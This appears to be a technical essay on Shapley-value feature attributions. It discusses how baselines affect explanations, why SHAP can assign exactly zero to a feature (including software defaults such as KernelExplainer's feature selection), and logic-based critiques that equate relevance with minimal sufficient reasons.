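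This is less surprising than it seems, because they scored each baseline against coalition values computed with that same baseline. In the four-feature sum, the attributions 1, 2, 3 and 4 predict every coalition's value perfectly when absent features are set to zero, and the attributions −4, −3, −2 and −1 do so when absent features are set to 5, so both would score exactly 1. The test can detect a bad estimate for a given baseline, but it can't be used to choose between baselines.

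Using the same replacement rule for all the explanations would make their scores comparable, but it would also favour the background closest to that rule. The test's designer would then have to defend the rule with the same arguments people use to defend a background.

### Evidence that could settle the choice for a given use

A useful test would measure something that does not depend on how anyone fills in absent features. What that is depends on the use.

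To find out which background best helps refused applicants, researchers could randomly assign them explanations based on different backgrounds, then record who later gets a loan and how much they had to change. The model would then score real applications, so nobody would need to invent values for missing features. Albini and colleagues took a step towards this with simulated applicants, but real applicants can't change each feature independently, and some will misread the explanation.

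To test which background best helps engineers find faults, researchers could plant known faults in a model, such as reliance on a customer's identification number, and compare how often engineers find them with each background. Some of the faults should affect only unusual inputs, since marginal filling might reveal faults that conditional filling hides. The test should also include models with no planted fault, so that researchers can tell whether a background makes every feature look suspicious.

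Analysts who review a model's decisions mainly need explanations that help them notice when the model is wrong. A larger version of the study with fraud analysts could measure whether explanations do this, if it included enough of the model's mistakes. It should compute attributions accurately and report separately how often analysts accept wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones.

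Sometimes the question determines the background. If a regulator asks why a bank refused an applicant when it accepted others, the background is the accepted applicants. Even if an experiment showed that people prefer explanations based on another group, those explanations would not answer the regulator. The bank still needs enough rows, which it can check by drawing several samples from the accepted applicants and seeing whether the reasons it plans to report stay the same.

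Whoever chooses the background can also choose it to lower a particular feature's attribution. A regulator should therefore specify the comparison group before seeing any attributions, and require the bank to keep the exact background rows so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

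## Why a feature receives exactly zero

If the bank keeps its background rows, someone else can reproduce its attributions but still not know why a feature received exactly zero. The model may ignore the feature, or it may rely on it heavily in a way that the chosen background doesn't reveal. Positive and negative effects may also cancel, or the software may discard the feature before computing the attributions. The examples below use a baseline or marginal filling, because conditional filling can give a nonzero attribution even to a feature that the model ignores.

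An attribution reported as zero may not be exactly zero. Merrick and Taly report 0.00 for their loan applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio, but they rounded those figures to two decimals. Conversely, floating-point error can turn an attribution that should be zero into a tiny nonzero number, just as 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ in Python. KernelExplainer corrects this by setting anything smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ in magnitude to zero.

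### The model does not use the feature

Suppose a model has three features but computes f = 2x₁ + 3x₂. For the input (1, 2, 9) and an all-zeros baseline, the attributions are 2, 6 and 0. The attribution for x₃ stays 0 if its baseline value changes to −50 or 1,000, or if we explain a different input.

Some kinds of model are more likely than others to leave a feature unused. A decision tree uses only the features it splits on, and a lasso regression sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A neural network rarely leaves an input completely unused, because training usually leaves at least small weights on it. If a network's attribution is exactly zero for a feature that varies in the background, one of the other causes is more likely.

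TreeExplainer, the SHAP routine for tree-based models, can give an unused feature a nonzero attribution. If the user supplies no background, it uses a path-dependent method. When the tree splits on an absent feature, this method follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

Suppose a tree splits first on x₂, and both branches then split on x₁ in the same way, giving 10 if x₁ is high and 0 if it is low, so the output depends only on x₁. Half of the training rows went left. x₁ was high for 10% of the rows on the left and 90% of those on the right. We want to explain an input that goes left and has a high x₁.

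| Features present | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 5 |
| x₁ | 10 |
| x₂ | 1 |
| both | 10 |

If x₂ comes first it adds −4, and if it comes second it adds nothing, so it receives −2, and x₁ receives 7. With a background and marginal filling, x₂ would receive 0. A random forest could grow such a tree, since only a random subset of the features is available at each split. A feature that no tree splits on receives exactly zero in both versions.

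### The feature is constant in the background

Suppose the model is f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1, and x₂ is 1 in every background row and in the explained input. Then x₂ receives zero because its value is 1 whether it is present or absent, and its contribution of 4 is part of the base value.

If x₂ was also constant in the training data, whether a new value could change the predictions depends on the type of model. A decision tree divides the training rows into groups by comparing a feature with a threshold. A constant column puts every row on the same side of any threshold, so the tree can't split on it, and its predictions won't change if x₂ later takes a new value.

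In a neural network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias. If x₂ is 1 in every training row, its weight also adds a constant, just as the bias does. A unit that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 then has the same output on every training row as one that computes 3x₁ + 5, so both fit the training data equally well.

Training usually adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The weight on x₂ therefore changes along with the bias if the column is all ones, and it can become large. If the column is all zeros, the weight keeps its random starting value unless the training procedure also shrinks weights. Subtracting each column's mean, a common step in preparing data for a network, turns every constant column into zeros.

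Suppose x₂ is 1 if an applicant lives in the bank's home country and 0 otherwise, and all past applicants live there. The bank uses a network that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1. With past applicants as the background, x₂ receives zero for each of them. For the first foreign applicant, x₂ is 0 and therefore receives −4. This lowers the output by 4, although nothing in the data supports the change. A decision tree trained on the same data would not use x₂, so x₂ would still receive zero.

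Like the tree, linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients ignores a constant column, provided the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept. The intercept can then make the same contribution to predictions as the column without adding to the penalty, so the column's coefficient is zero.

A feature can also be constant in the background but vary in the training data. This happens when the user picks a narrow comparison group, such as the older men in the mortality study, or when a small sample contains no row with a rare value. Even a decision tree may then rely heavily on a feature that receives zero.

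### The missingness property

It is easy to misread Lundberg and Lee's missingness axiom as a rule about features whose value is zero or blank in the data.

In their framework, every explained input x comes with a list x′ of ones and zeros that records which features are present. The explanation is itself a small linear model,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M,

where M is the number of features and z′ records a coalition in the same way. Missingness requires φᵢ = 0 whenever x′ᵢ = 0. An applicant with an income of zero has a known income, so x′ is 1 for that feature and the axiom doesn't apply. For tabular data, x′ normally consists entirely of ones. Word counts are an exception, since LIME sets x′ to 0 for every word that does not occur in the text.

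Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires g(x′) to equal the model's output. If x′ᵢ is 0, the explanation multiplies φᵢ by zero, so φᵢ could be 5 or −1,000 without affecting the total. The missingness axiom excludes such values by requiring φᵢ to be 0. Lundberg has called it a minor bookkeeping property, and in practice it matters only for constant features.

When a feature has the same value in the explained input and in every background row, the model receives the same input whether the feature is present or absent. The feature gets zero under the dummy property if the software counts it as present, and under missingness if the software leaves it out. SHAP's KernelExplainer leaves it out. Its documented `varying_groups` method finds the features whose values in the explained input differ from those in at least one background row. KernelExplainer estimates attributions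 for these features and gives the others zero.

Lundberg and Lee need missingness to adapt the uniqueness proof from game theory. Missingness is no reason to prefer SHAP to the six earlier methods they unify, because all six satisfy it.

### The explained input matches the baseline

With a single baseline, a feature can vary widely in the data and still receive zero for a particular input. In the three-feature model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ + 4x₃, the input (1, 2, 1) has attributions of 4, 0 and 0 against the baseline (0, 2, 1). Features 2 and 3 match the baseline, so feature 1 receives the whole difference in output. If the input is (1, 3, 1) instead, feature 2 no longer matches the baseline, and the attributions are 4.5, 3.5 and 0.

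An all-zeros baseline causes such matches for every absent binary feature, a problem that *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* calls zero-baseline insensitivity. Suppose a model computes the risk of flu as

0.1 + 0.3 × fever + 0.2 × cough,

and a patient has a cough but no fever, which gives a risk of 0.3. Against a baseline with neither symptom, cough receives 0.2 and fever receives 0. Against a population in which half the patients have each symptom, the base value is 0.35, cough receives 0.10 and fever receives −0.15. The lack of fever is the main reason why this patient's risk is below average, but the all-zeros baseline can't show it.

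Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for neural networks, has the same limitation. Lundberg and Lee note that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero, so an input of zero receives no credit.

Changing the baseline to all ones doesn't solve the problem. The patient's lack of fever would then receive −0.3, but the cough would match the baseline and receive 0. Izzo and colleagues discuss using the data row furthest from the input being explained as the baseline. For this patient, the ideal row would have a fever and no cough, giving fever −0.3 and cough 0.2. But if the data contain no such row, the furthest one differs from the patient on only one symptom, and the other symptom receives zero again. Izzo and colleagues also object that these explanations are incoherent because the baseline depends on the data. A patient with a fever and no cough would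 also have a different baseline, which makes the two patients' attributions hard to compare.

Standardising the data works better, because an all-zeros baseline then represents the average. If 20% of patients have a fever, the feature's standard deviation is 0.4, and a patient without a fever has a standardised value of (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. This differs from the baseline of zero, so in the flu model the lack of fever receives 0.3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06. However, the baseline patient has a fever value of 0.2, which no real patient can have because the feature is either 0 or 1.

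Izzo and colleagues build a neutral baseline from quantiles, but this only partly avoids the problem. Every quantile of a yes-or-no feature is either 0 or 1, so the feature still receives zero for everyone who shares the baseline's value. The same is true of any single baseline that describes a possible person, because it must give the feature one of its two values. A background needs several rows to contain both.

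### The model is flat between the two values

A feature can differ from its baseline value and still receive zero if switching between the two values never changes the model's output. Take f = min(x₁, 5) + x₂, which does not change with x₁ once x₁ reaches 5. For the input (7, 1) and the baseline (6, 0), x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1. If the baseline value of x₁ were 3, x₁ would receive 2.

In tree-based models, a feature often receives exactly zero even though its value differs from the baseline, because the output changes only at the trees' thresholds. If a tree splits income only at 30,000 and 50,000, then incomes of 35,000 and 42,000 produce the same output if nothing else changes. An applicant who earns 42,000 therefore receives zero for income against a baseline of 35,000, even if an income below 30,000 or above 50,000 would change the decision.

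A larger background makes such zeros less likely. In the example with min(x₁, 5), x₁ receives exactly zero only if it is at least 5 in every background row. If it is at least 5 in 99 rows and 3 in the other, the attribution is 2/100 = 0.02, so one row is enough to show that the model uses the feature.

Features can also receive zero because of which output is explained. In the earlier example, the bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.5. Suppose the applicant scores 0.35, the baseline scores 0.20, and every mixture of their feature values also scores below 0.5. If the bank explains the decision, the output is "refuse" for every coalition, so all features receive zero. If it explains the score instead, the attributions sum to 0.15, the difference between the two scores.

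Probabilities near 0 or 1 cause a similar problem. Many networks compute a raw score and convert it into a probability with the logistic function. In single-precision arithmetic, raw scores of 20 and 25 both become exactly 1, so a feature that raises the score from 20 to 25 appears to do nothing. Explaining the raw score avoids this.

### Positive and negative effects cancel

A background with several rows makes accidental matches less likely, but comparisons with different rows can cancel. The table shows attributions for the input (1, 2, 1) in the three-feature model.

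| Background | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 8 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Both rows | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With both rows as background, features 1 and 3 receive zero for different reasons. Feature 3 has the same value in the explained input and both rows. Feature 1 is higher in the explained input than in one row and lower than in the other, and the two effects are equally large, so they cancel.

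Effects can also cancel within a single comparison. Suppose x₁ records whether a patient takes a drug, x₂ records whether they have a certain condition, and the model is f = 2x₁x₂ − x₁. The drug lowers the output by 1 in patients without the condition and raises it by 1 in patients with it. For a patient with both, against a baseline with neither, the drug adds −1 if it comes first and +1 if it comes second. The drug therefore receives 0 and the condition receives 1, even though the condition affects the output only in patients who take the drug.

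Sarpong and Commey list an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that a feature that changes the prediction receive a nonzero attribution. Shapley attributions satisfy this when the explained input and a single baseline differ in only one feature, because efficiency then gives that feature the entire difference in prediction. They can violate it when several features differ, as the drug example shows, or when the background has several rows.

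How often effects cancel exactly depends on the data. In a linear model under marginal filling, a feature receives zero when its value equals the background mean. This can easily happen when the background has only a few rows and the values are whole numbers. For example, a 40-year-old compared with two people aged 30 and 50 would receive zero for age. An exact match would hardly ever occur with a hundred rows and incomes recorded to the penny. Partial cancellation, which leaves an attribution close to zero, is much more common.

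### KernelExplainer keeps ten features

KernelExplainer estimates attributions by fitting a linear model to the outputs of many coalitions. By default, it first runs a lasso-based selection step that keeps only a fixed number of features, and the rest receive zero. According to the SHAP documentation, the default number has been ten since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025.

The effect is largest for models with many inputs. The credit card data that Izzo and colleagues used have 23 features. With the current default, KernelExplainer would assign zero to at least 13 of them for every client, even if the model used all 23. It selects features separately for each input it explains, so a feature may receive zero for one client and a nonzero attribution for another.

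The step also changes the attributions of the remaining features. Suppose a model adds up twelve features, the baseline is all zeros, and the explained input is (1, 2, 3, …, 12). The correct attributions are the numbers 1 to 12, which sum to 78. If the selection keeps the ten largest, the first two features receive 0 instead of 1 and 2. KernelExplainer still makes the attributions sum to 78, so it distributes the missing 3 among the other ten features. If the regression uses every coalition, it splits the 3 equally and each of the ten gains 0.3. The resulting attributions are 0, 0, 3.3, 4.3 and so on up to 12.3.

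Earlier versions also had a selection step, but applied it only if they had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. They used AIC, which weighs a model's fit against its size, to set the number of features. For a model with d features, KernelExplainer by default evaluates up to 2d + 2,048 of the 2^d − 2 coalitions that are neither empty nor full.

| Features that vary | Possible coalitions | Share evaluated by default | Selection before 0.47.0 | Selection since 0.47.0 |
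|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 100% | no | keeps all 10 |
| 11 | 2,046 | 100% | no | drops 1 |
| 12 | 4,094 | 51% | no | drops 2 |
| 13 | 8,190 | 25% | no | drops 3 |
| 14 | 16,382 | 13% | yes, by AIC | drops 4 |

With eleven features, KernelExplainer runs the model on every coalition, so it could compute exact attributions, but its default setting still discards a feature. Someone with eleven to thirteen features who upgrades the software will see new zero attributions, even though the model, input and background haven't changed.

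SHAP's *Release notes* for version 0.47.0 omit the new default, though the developers had announced it long before. A tutorial for Contextual AI, a library for explaining models, shows an old warning that the change would come in version 0.29. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions. For KernelExplainer, the report should include the software version and the selection setting.

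Users can turn the selection off by setting the option `l1_reg` to 0 or False, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation. If the attribution is still zero, the selection was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

In a single explanation of a text model, words can receive zero for different reasons. Suppose a model counts 5,000 words, the baseline is all zeros, and a review contains 30 of those words. KernelExplainer gives zero to the 4,970 absent words because they match the baseline. It then selects ten of the other 30 and gives zero to the remaining 20. Turning off the selection can restore credit to those 20, but the absent words will still receive zero.

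### A hundred background rows can miss a rare value

SHAP has another default that can produce zeros. In its newer interface, a component called a masker fills in absent features. According to the SHAP documentation, the standard tabular masker uses at most 100 rows by default and takes a sample if the user supplies more. The masker that groups related features has the same limit.

Suppose 1% of people have filed for bankruptcy, and a linear model adds 50 points of risk for it. With the full data as background, someone who has never been bankrupt receives 50 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.5 for this feature. A random sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no one who has been bankrupt. The feature is then constant in the background, so everyone who has never been bankrupt receives exactly zero for it. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing exactly one bankrupt person, which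 gives the correct −0.5, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives −1 or lower.

People who have been bankrupt are affected much less. When the background contains no bankrupt person, the feature receives 50 in their explanations, close to the correct 49.5. Such a background therefore removes the feature only from the explanations of the 99% of people who have never been bankrupt.

More background rows reduce the risk. The CRAN documentation for kernelshap, an R package, recommends up to 500 rows and describes a default sample of 200.

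| Background rows | Chance of missing a value found in 1% of people | In 0.1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

To keep the chance of missing a rare value below 5%, a user needs a random sample of about three divided by the value's frequency, or 300 rows for a frequency of 1%. A user could include the value in a smaller sample by adding a few rows by hand, but this changes the comparison group unless the user also weights the rows. Repeating the calculation may not reveal the problem, because SHAP's sampling function uses a fixed random seed by default and draws the same rows each time.

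For years, users could easily overlook this sampling. In a 2024 discussion in SHAP's GitHub repository, a reviewer suggested that a warning should state how many rows the software would keep. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a message, but at a level that Python hides by default.

When a user calls KernelExplainer directly with a table, it keeps every row. In the Contextual AI tutorial, it prints a warning that 891 rows could be slow but doesn't drop any.

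The behaviour of TreeExplainer is less clear. A user on GitHub reported that it always seemed to cut the background to 100 rows, and quoted the code responsible. A maintainer replied that TreeExplainer should warn about slow runtimes but should not drop rows. The release notes for version 0.52.0 list a fix for an unreachable warning about large datasets. The warning may have been unreachable because the background had already been cut to 100 rows, as the user reported, but there are other possible reasons.

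Users can check whether the software used all the rows they supplied, without reading the code. Under marginal filling, the base value should equal the model's average output over those rows, in the same units. If it doesn't, the software probably used fewer rows, and users can create the masker themselves with a higher `max_samples`.

### The deep explainer can miss effects

SHAP's routine for neural networks builds on DeepLIFT. It computes multipliers one layer at a time and combines them to get a multiplier for each feature. A feature's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference, so a feature that matches the reference receives zero, just as in an exact calculation.

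But this method can also give zero where the exact Shapley attribution is not zero. One example is a network with a single unit, f = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with the input (3, −4) and the baseline (0, 0). The method treats the sum and the maximum as separate steps. The sum changes from 0 to −1, but the unit's output stays at 0. The multiplier for the maximum is therefore 0/(−1) = 0, and both features receive zero.

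An exact calculation also includes the coalitions in between. The output is 3 with only x₁ present and 0 with only x₂ present. So x₁ adds 3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 1.5, and x₂ receives −1.5. The deep explainer captures neither effect because it compares only the two endpoints. Large networks contain many such units, and a feature receives exactly zero overall only if it loses its credit in all of them or the remaining amounts cancel.

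### Finding the cause of a zero

It makes sense to rule out the software first, by turning off the selection step and checking how many background rows the software used. The next step is to compare the feature's value in the explained input with its values in those rows. If they are all the same, that is enough to explain the zero, whether or not the model uses the feature.

To find out whether a model responds to the feature, the user can repeat the calculation with a reference value that doesn't occur in the data. In the home-country example, a reference value of 0 gives x₂ an attribution of 4 in the network and 0 in the tree. The nonzero result shows that the network responds to the feature, but the response may not be sensible, since the training data contained no such value.

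A single such test can't prove that a model ignores a feature. In the model f = x₁x₂, changing x₂ has no effect while x₁ is zero in both the explained input and the reference. Trying several values and varying the other features as well gives stronger evidence. It is easier to look for splits on the feature in a tree, or to read its coefficient in a linear model.

If the feature's value differs from its value in some background rows, computing the attributions against each row separately can help explain the zero. Opposite signs indicate that the comparisons cancel. If every result is zero, the model's output may not depend on the feature over that range, or effects may cancel within each comparison. The user can tell these apart by changing the feature to its reference value in several coalitions and checking whether the output changes.

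| Cause of the zero | What the model does with the feature | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused feature | Ignores it | Reference values from outside the data still give zero, whatever the other features are |
| Constant in training, decision tree | Ignores it, because it cannot split on it | Inspect the column, then look for splits |
| Constant in training, neural network | May give it a large weight, as an extra bias | Inspect the column, then use a reference value from outside the data |
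| Constant only in the background | May rely on it heavily | Compare the column in the background with the full data |
| Match with a single baseline | May rely on it heavily | Use a different baseline value |
| Flat between input and reference | Responds to it elsewhere | Use a reference value further away |
| Cancellation between background rows | Responds to it in opposite directions | Look at the single-reference results |
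| Cancellation between coalitions | Responds differently depending on other features | Change the feature in several coalitions and compare the signs |
| Selection step in KernelExplainer | May use it, often with a smaller effect than the features kept | Set `l1_reg` to 0 |
| Approximation in the deep explainer | May use it | Compute exact attributions with the same background |

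## Whether a zero should mean that the feature is irrelevant

A refused applicant who sees a zero next to a feature will probably conclude that the feature didn't matter to the decision. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors argue that an explanation ought to justify this conclusion and that Shapley attributions often don't. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature that matters, in the sense these critics take from logic, can receive zero, and that one that doesn't matter can receive more.

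### Minimal sufficient reasons

Suppose a bank approves everyone who passes at least two of three checks, and an applicant passes the first two and fails the third. The two passes guarantee approval regardless of the third result.

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if every possible input that shares the explained input's values on those features gets the same prediction. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For this applicant, the only minimal sufficient reason is the first two checks together, so the third check is irrelevant.

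Irrelevance in this sense applies to one prediction. The model still uses the third check, which decides the outcome for anyone who passes exactly one of the other two.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, support the definition by showing that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of features that can flip the prediction when changed together. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would leave a set that can no longer flip the prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed, either to keep the prediction or to change it.

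### A relevant feature at zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a classifier with four yes-or-no features, which we can read as another bank's rule. Under the standard procedure, an applicant must pass both an income check and a debt check. Under the simplified procedure, only one check counts, and the fourth feature records which one. The applicant in question fails both checks and falls under the simplified procedure, with the debt check as the one that counts. The bank therefore refuses the application, and the output is 0.

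The refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons. The first is failing both checks, which guarantees a refusal under either procedure. The second is failing the debt check when debt is the one that counts, which also guarantees a refusal under either procedure because the standard procedure requires a pass on debt too. The choice of check is therefore relevant, since it is part of the second reason, but the procedure is irrelevant because it is part of neither.

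To compute the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. The table gives the value of each coalition, which is the share of matching inputs that the bank approves.

| Checks present | Neither of the other features | Procedure | Choice of check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| income | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| debt | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
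| income and debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure adds 1/8 to the value of the empty coalition and of each coalition of one other feature. It adds 1/4 to the value of the coalition of the income check and the choice of check, and nothing to the rest. With four features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/4, and coalitions of one or two features each have a weight of 1/12. The procedure's Shapley value is therefore 1/32 + 3/96 + 1/48 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

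The choice of check adds 1/8 when only the income result is present, and 1/4 when the procedure is also present. The choice subtracts the same amounts when the debt result is present instead of the income result. It adds nothing to any other coalition, so its contributions cancel and it receives exactly zero, which is less than the irrelevant procedure receives. The income and debt results receive −0.125 and −0.333.

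This is a case of cancellation caused by a symmetry. The choice of check switches between two features that play the same role and have the same value for this applicant. Huang and Marques-Silva use this symmetry to construct more examples. They take any yes-or-no function, copy it with a new set of features, and add one feature that switches between the two copies. If the features in both copies have suitable matching values, the switch is relevant but receives zero.

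The recipe proves that such functions exist for every odd number of features from three up, but not that they are common. With seven features, it guarantees at least 254 of them out of 2^128 possible functions.

### How often the two measures disagree

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two constant ones. They report the share of functions for which at least one of the 16 inputs shows a given disagreement. Dividing their counts by the 1,048,544 inputs across all these functions gives the share of predictions affected, which is much lower.

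| Disagreement | Functions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature receives a nonzero attribution | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in magnitude | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature receives zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature receives zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest attribution of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

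Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients. In a tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe, this happened for 82 of the 486 possible inputs.

They report only two patients for whom a relevant feature received exactly zero, and in both cases it was the zone where the patient lived. Petechiae, small spots on the skin, were enough on their own to guarantee the prediction. The zone helped guarantee it only in combination with the patient's age, seizures and headache. Gender was irrelevant but received 0.0004 for one patient and −0.0003 for the other. These scores count as failures under the critics' definition, but they would hardly mislead a doctor.

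### Numerical and smooth models

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show the same problem in models whose outputs are ordinary numbers, so it does not come only from coding the classes as 0 and 1, as these examples do. They count two predictions as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Their simplest model has two yes-or-no features and a number α that can be as large as one likes.

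| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is (1, 1). Keeping x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average output is 1 − α with no feature present, 1 with x₁ present, 1 + α with x₂ present, and 1 with both. So x₁ adds α if it comes first and −α if it comes second, and it receives the average, which is zero. Feature x₂ adds 2α if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it receives α.

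Létoffé and colleagues then build a model with continuous features that has the same four averages. This model is Lipschitz continuous, so its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers often want this property because it limits the effect of small manipulations. A last construction smooths the corners so the function can be differentiated any number of times. The attributions stay the same throughout because they depend only on the four averages, which can still cancel when the function is smooth.

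### Whether another background would help

All of these calculations use a uniform background with independent features, for which marginal and conditional filling agree. Few real populations are like that. In the example with the two procedures, suppose that 60% of applicants pass the debt check and the other features stay at 50%. The choice of check, which is relevant, then receives 0.017 instead of exactly zero, but the irrelevant procedure still receives more, at 0.092. With a single baseline that differs from the applicant on all four features, the choice of check receives zero again and the procedure receives 1/6.

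Changing the background can fix a particular example, but mostly the same problem then appears in other models. In the two-feature model, the zero depends on x₂ being 1 in half of the background. If x₂ is 1 in 60% of it, x₁ receives −0.2α, but replacing the output 1 − 6α with 1 − 8α brings the zero back. No background of this kind rules out all such examples.

Huang and Marques-Silva report that single baselines did even worse in their initial experiments, though they give no figures. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, add that a baseline is well defined only if every feature is yes-or-no and the baseline has the opposite value from the explained input on each. Otherwise the calculation leaves out some possible inputs, and changing the model's output for those inputs would change which features are relevant without changing the attributions. This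 objection is fair if an explanation has to cover every possible input, but it has less force for someone who wants to know why the bank treated two particular applicants differently.

### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the value function and not in Shapley's formula. Their 2025 paper keeps the formula and proposes new value functions, all based on whether an input gets the same prediction as the explained one:

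- the share of inputs matching the coalition that get the same prediction
- 1 if all of those inputs do, so that the coalition is sufficient, and 0 otherwise
- 1 if changing only the coalition's features can change the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

They prove that testing for sufficiency and testing for possible change give identical attributions. Another variant, which scores 1 when the coalition is not sufficient, only reverses their signs. The table applies the new functions to the applicant who failed both checks.

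| Value of a coalition | Income check | Debt check | Procedure | Choice of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | −0.125 | −0.333 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Share with the same prediction | 0.125 | 0.333 | −0.083 | 0 |
| 1 if sufficient | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 |

In the last row, a coalition is sufficient if it contains the debt check and either the income check or the choice of check. The debt check completes such a coalition unless it arrives before both of the other checks, which happens in a third of the orders, so it receives 2/3. The income check and the choice of check share the remaining 1/3.

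With the sufficiency test, a feature receives zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The proof has three steps.

1. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient coalition insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and nothing can cancel.
2. If feature i turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, the enlarged coalition contains a minimal sufficient reason, and that reason must include i. An irrelevant feature therefore never contributes.
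3. If i belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, it contributes 1 when it joins the other members of that reason. A relevant feature therefore receives more than zero.

Attributions with this guarantee can be harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values. For certain restricted Boolean circuits, fast algorithms can compute ordinary Shapley values exactly, but computing the new attributions is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that works for all such circuits probably doesn't exist. If the model comes as a complete table of inputs and outputs, the calculation is quick relative to the size of the table, but a table for 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion rows.

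For practical use, Létoffé and colleagues offer sSHAP, which replaces the model with one that outputs 1 if the original model's prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs the SHAP software on it. The change adds almost no running time. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, while sSHAP did so for none.

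However, sSHAP approximates the share of inputs with the same prediction, and this value function lacks the guarantee. For a yes-or-no classifier, it either leaves the attributions unchanged or reverses their signs. In the table, the choice of check still receives zero and the procedure still outranks it. The clean result on six trees with several classes therefore doesn't carry over to the two-class decisions that banks make.

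The sufficiency test also requires the user to decide which inputs are possible, instead of how to weight them. If the hospital in the earlier example counts pregnant men as possible, a feature could be relevant only because of how the model treats them.

### Average effect and logical necessity

One can reply that Shapley values were never meant to meet the critics' standard. A Shapley attribution measures a feature's average effect on the output, not whether the prediction logically depends on the feature's value.

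Someone might want the average because it shows that a failed check counted against an applicant who was approved anyway. For the applicant who passes two of three checks, a uniform background gives each pass 1/3 and the failed check −1/6. The sufficiency test gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which hides the failure's negative effect.

This happens whenever a feature can push the output in only one direction and its value works against the prediction. No minimal sufficient reason includes such a feature, so it is irrelevant however strongly it pushes. The simplified procedure is another example, since it made approval more likely for an applicant whom the bank refused. The same may be true of the absence of petechiae in one patient in the meningitis tree. It received −0.143, while two relevant features received 0.045 each. The critics count this as a failure, but a doctor might well want to know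 about the absence.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject signs as an explanation for the disagreement, because an irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the prediction either. They also found that in 55% of the four-feature functions, at least one input has an irrelevant feature and a relevant feature with the same sign. Opposing evidence accounts for many of the disagreements, but a reader can't use the sign to tell which features are irrelevant.

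Huang and Marques-Silva also anticipate the broader reply that the two measures are different. They can't see how any interpretation of an attribution would keep it from misleading people when an essential feature receives zero. They quote claims in earlier work that a feature with no influence receives zero, and that any effect shows up in the attributions. The first claim is true if "no influence" means that the feature adds nothing to any coalition. The second is false, since effects can cancel. The critics are therefore right that people have advertised Shapley values inaccurately, even if one rejects the critics' definition of relevance. Kumar and colleagues more mildly advise against using these attributions except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

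### Zero at one point and zero everywhere

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, who cite the critics among those who have found failures of Shapley values, point to a common confusion about what a zero covers. Their example is the function

f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂),

with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each term averages zero, so x₁ receives cos(2πx₁). At x₁ = 1/4 this is cos(π/2) = 0. At x₁ = 0.2 it is 0.31, at 0.3 it is −0.31, and at 0 it is 1. The function plainly uses x₁. In fact, x₁ = 1/4 is one of the points where the output changes fastest as x₁ changes.

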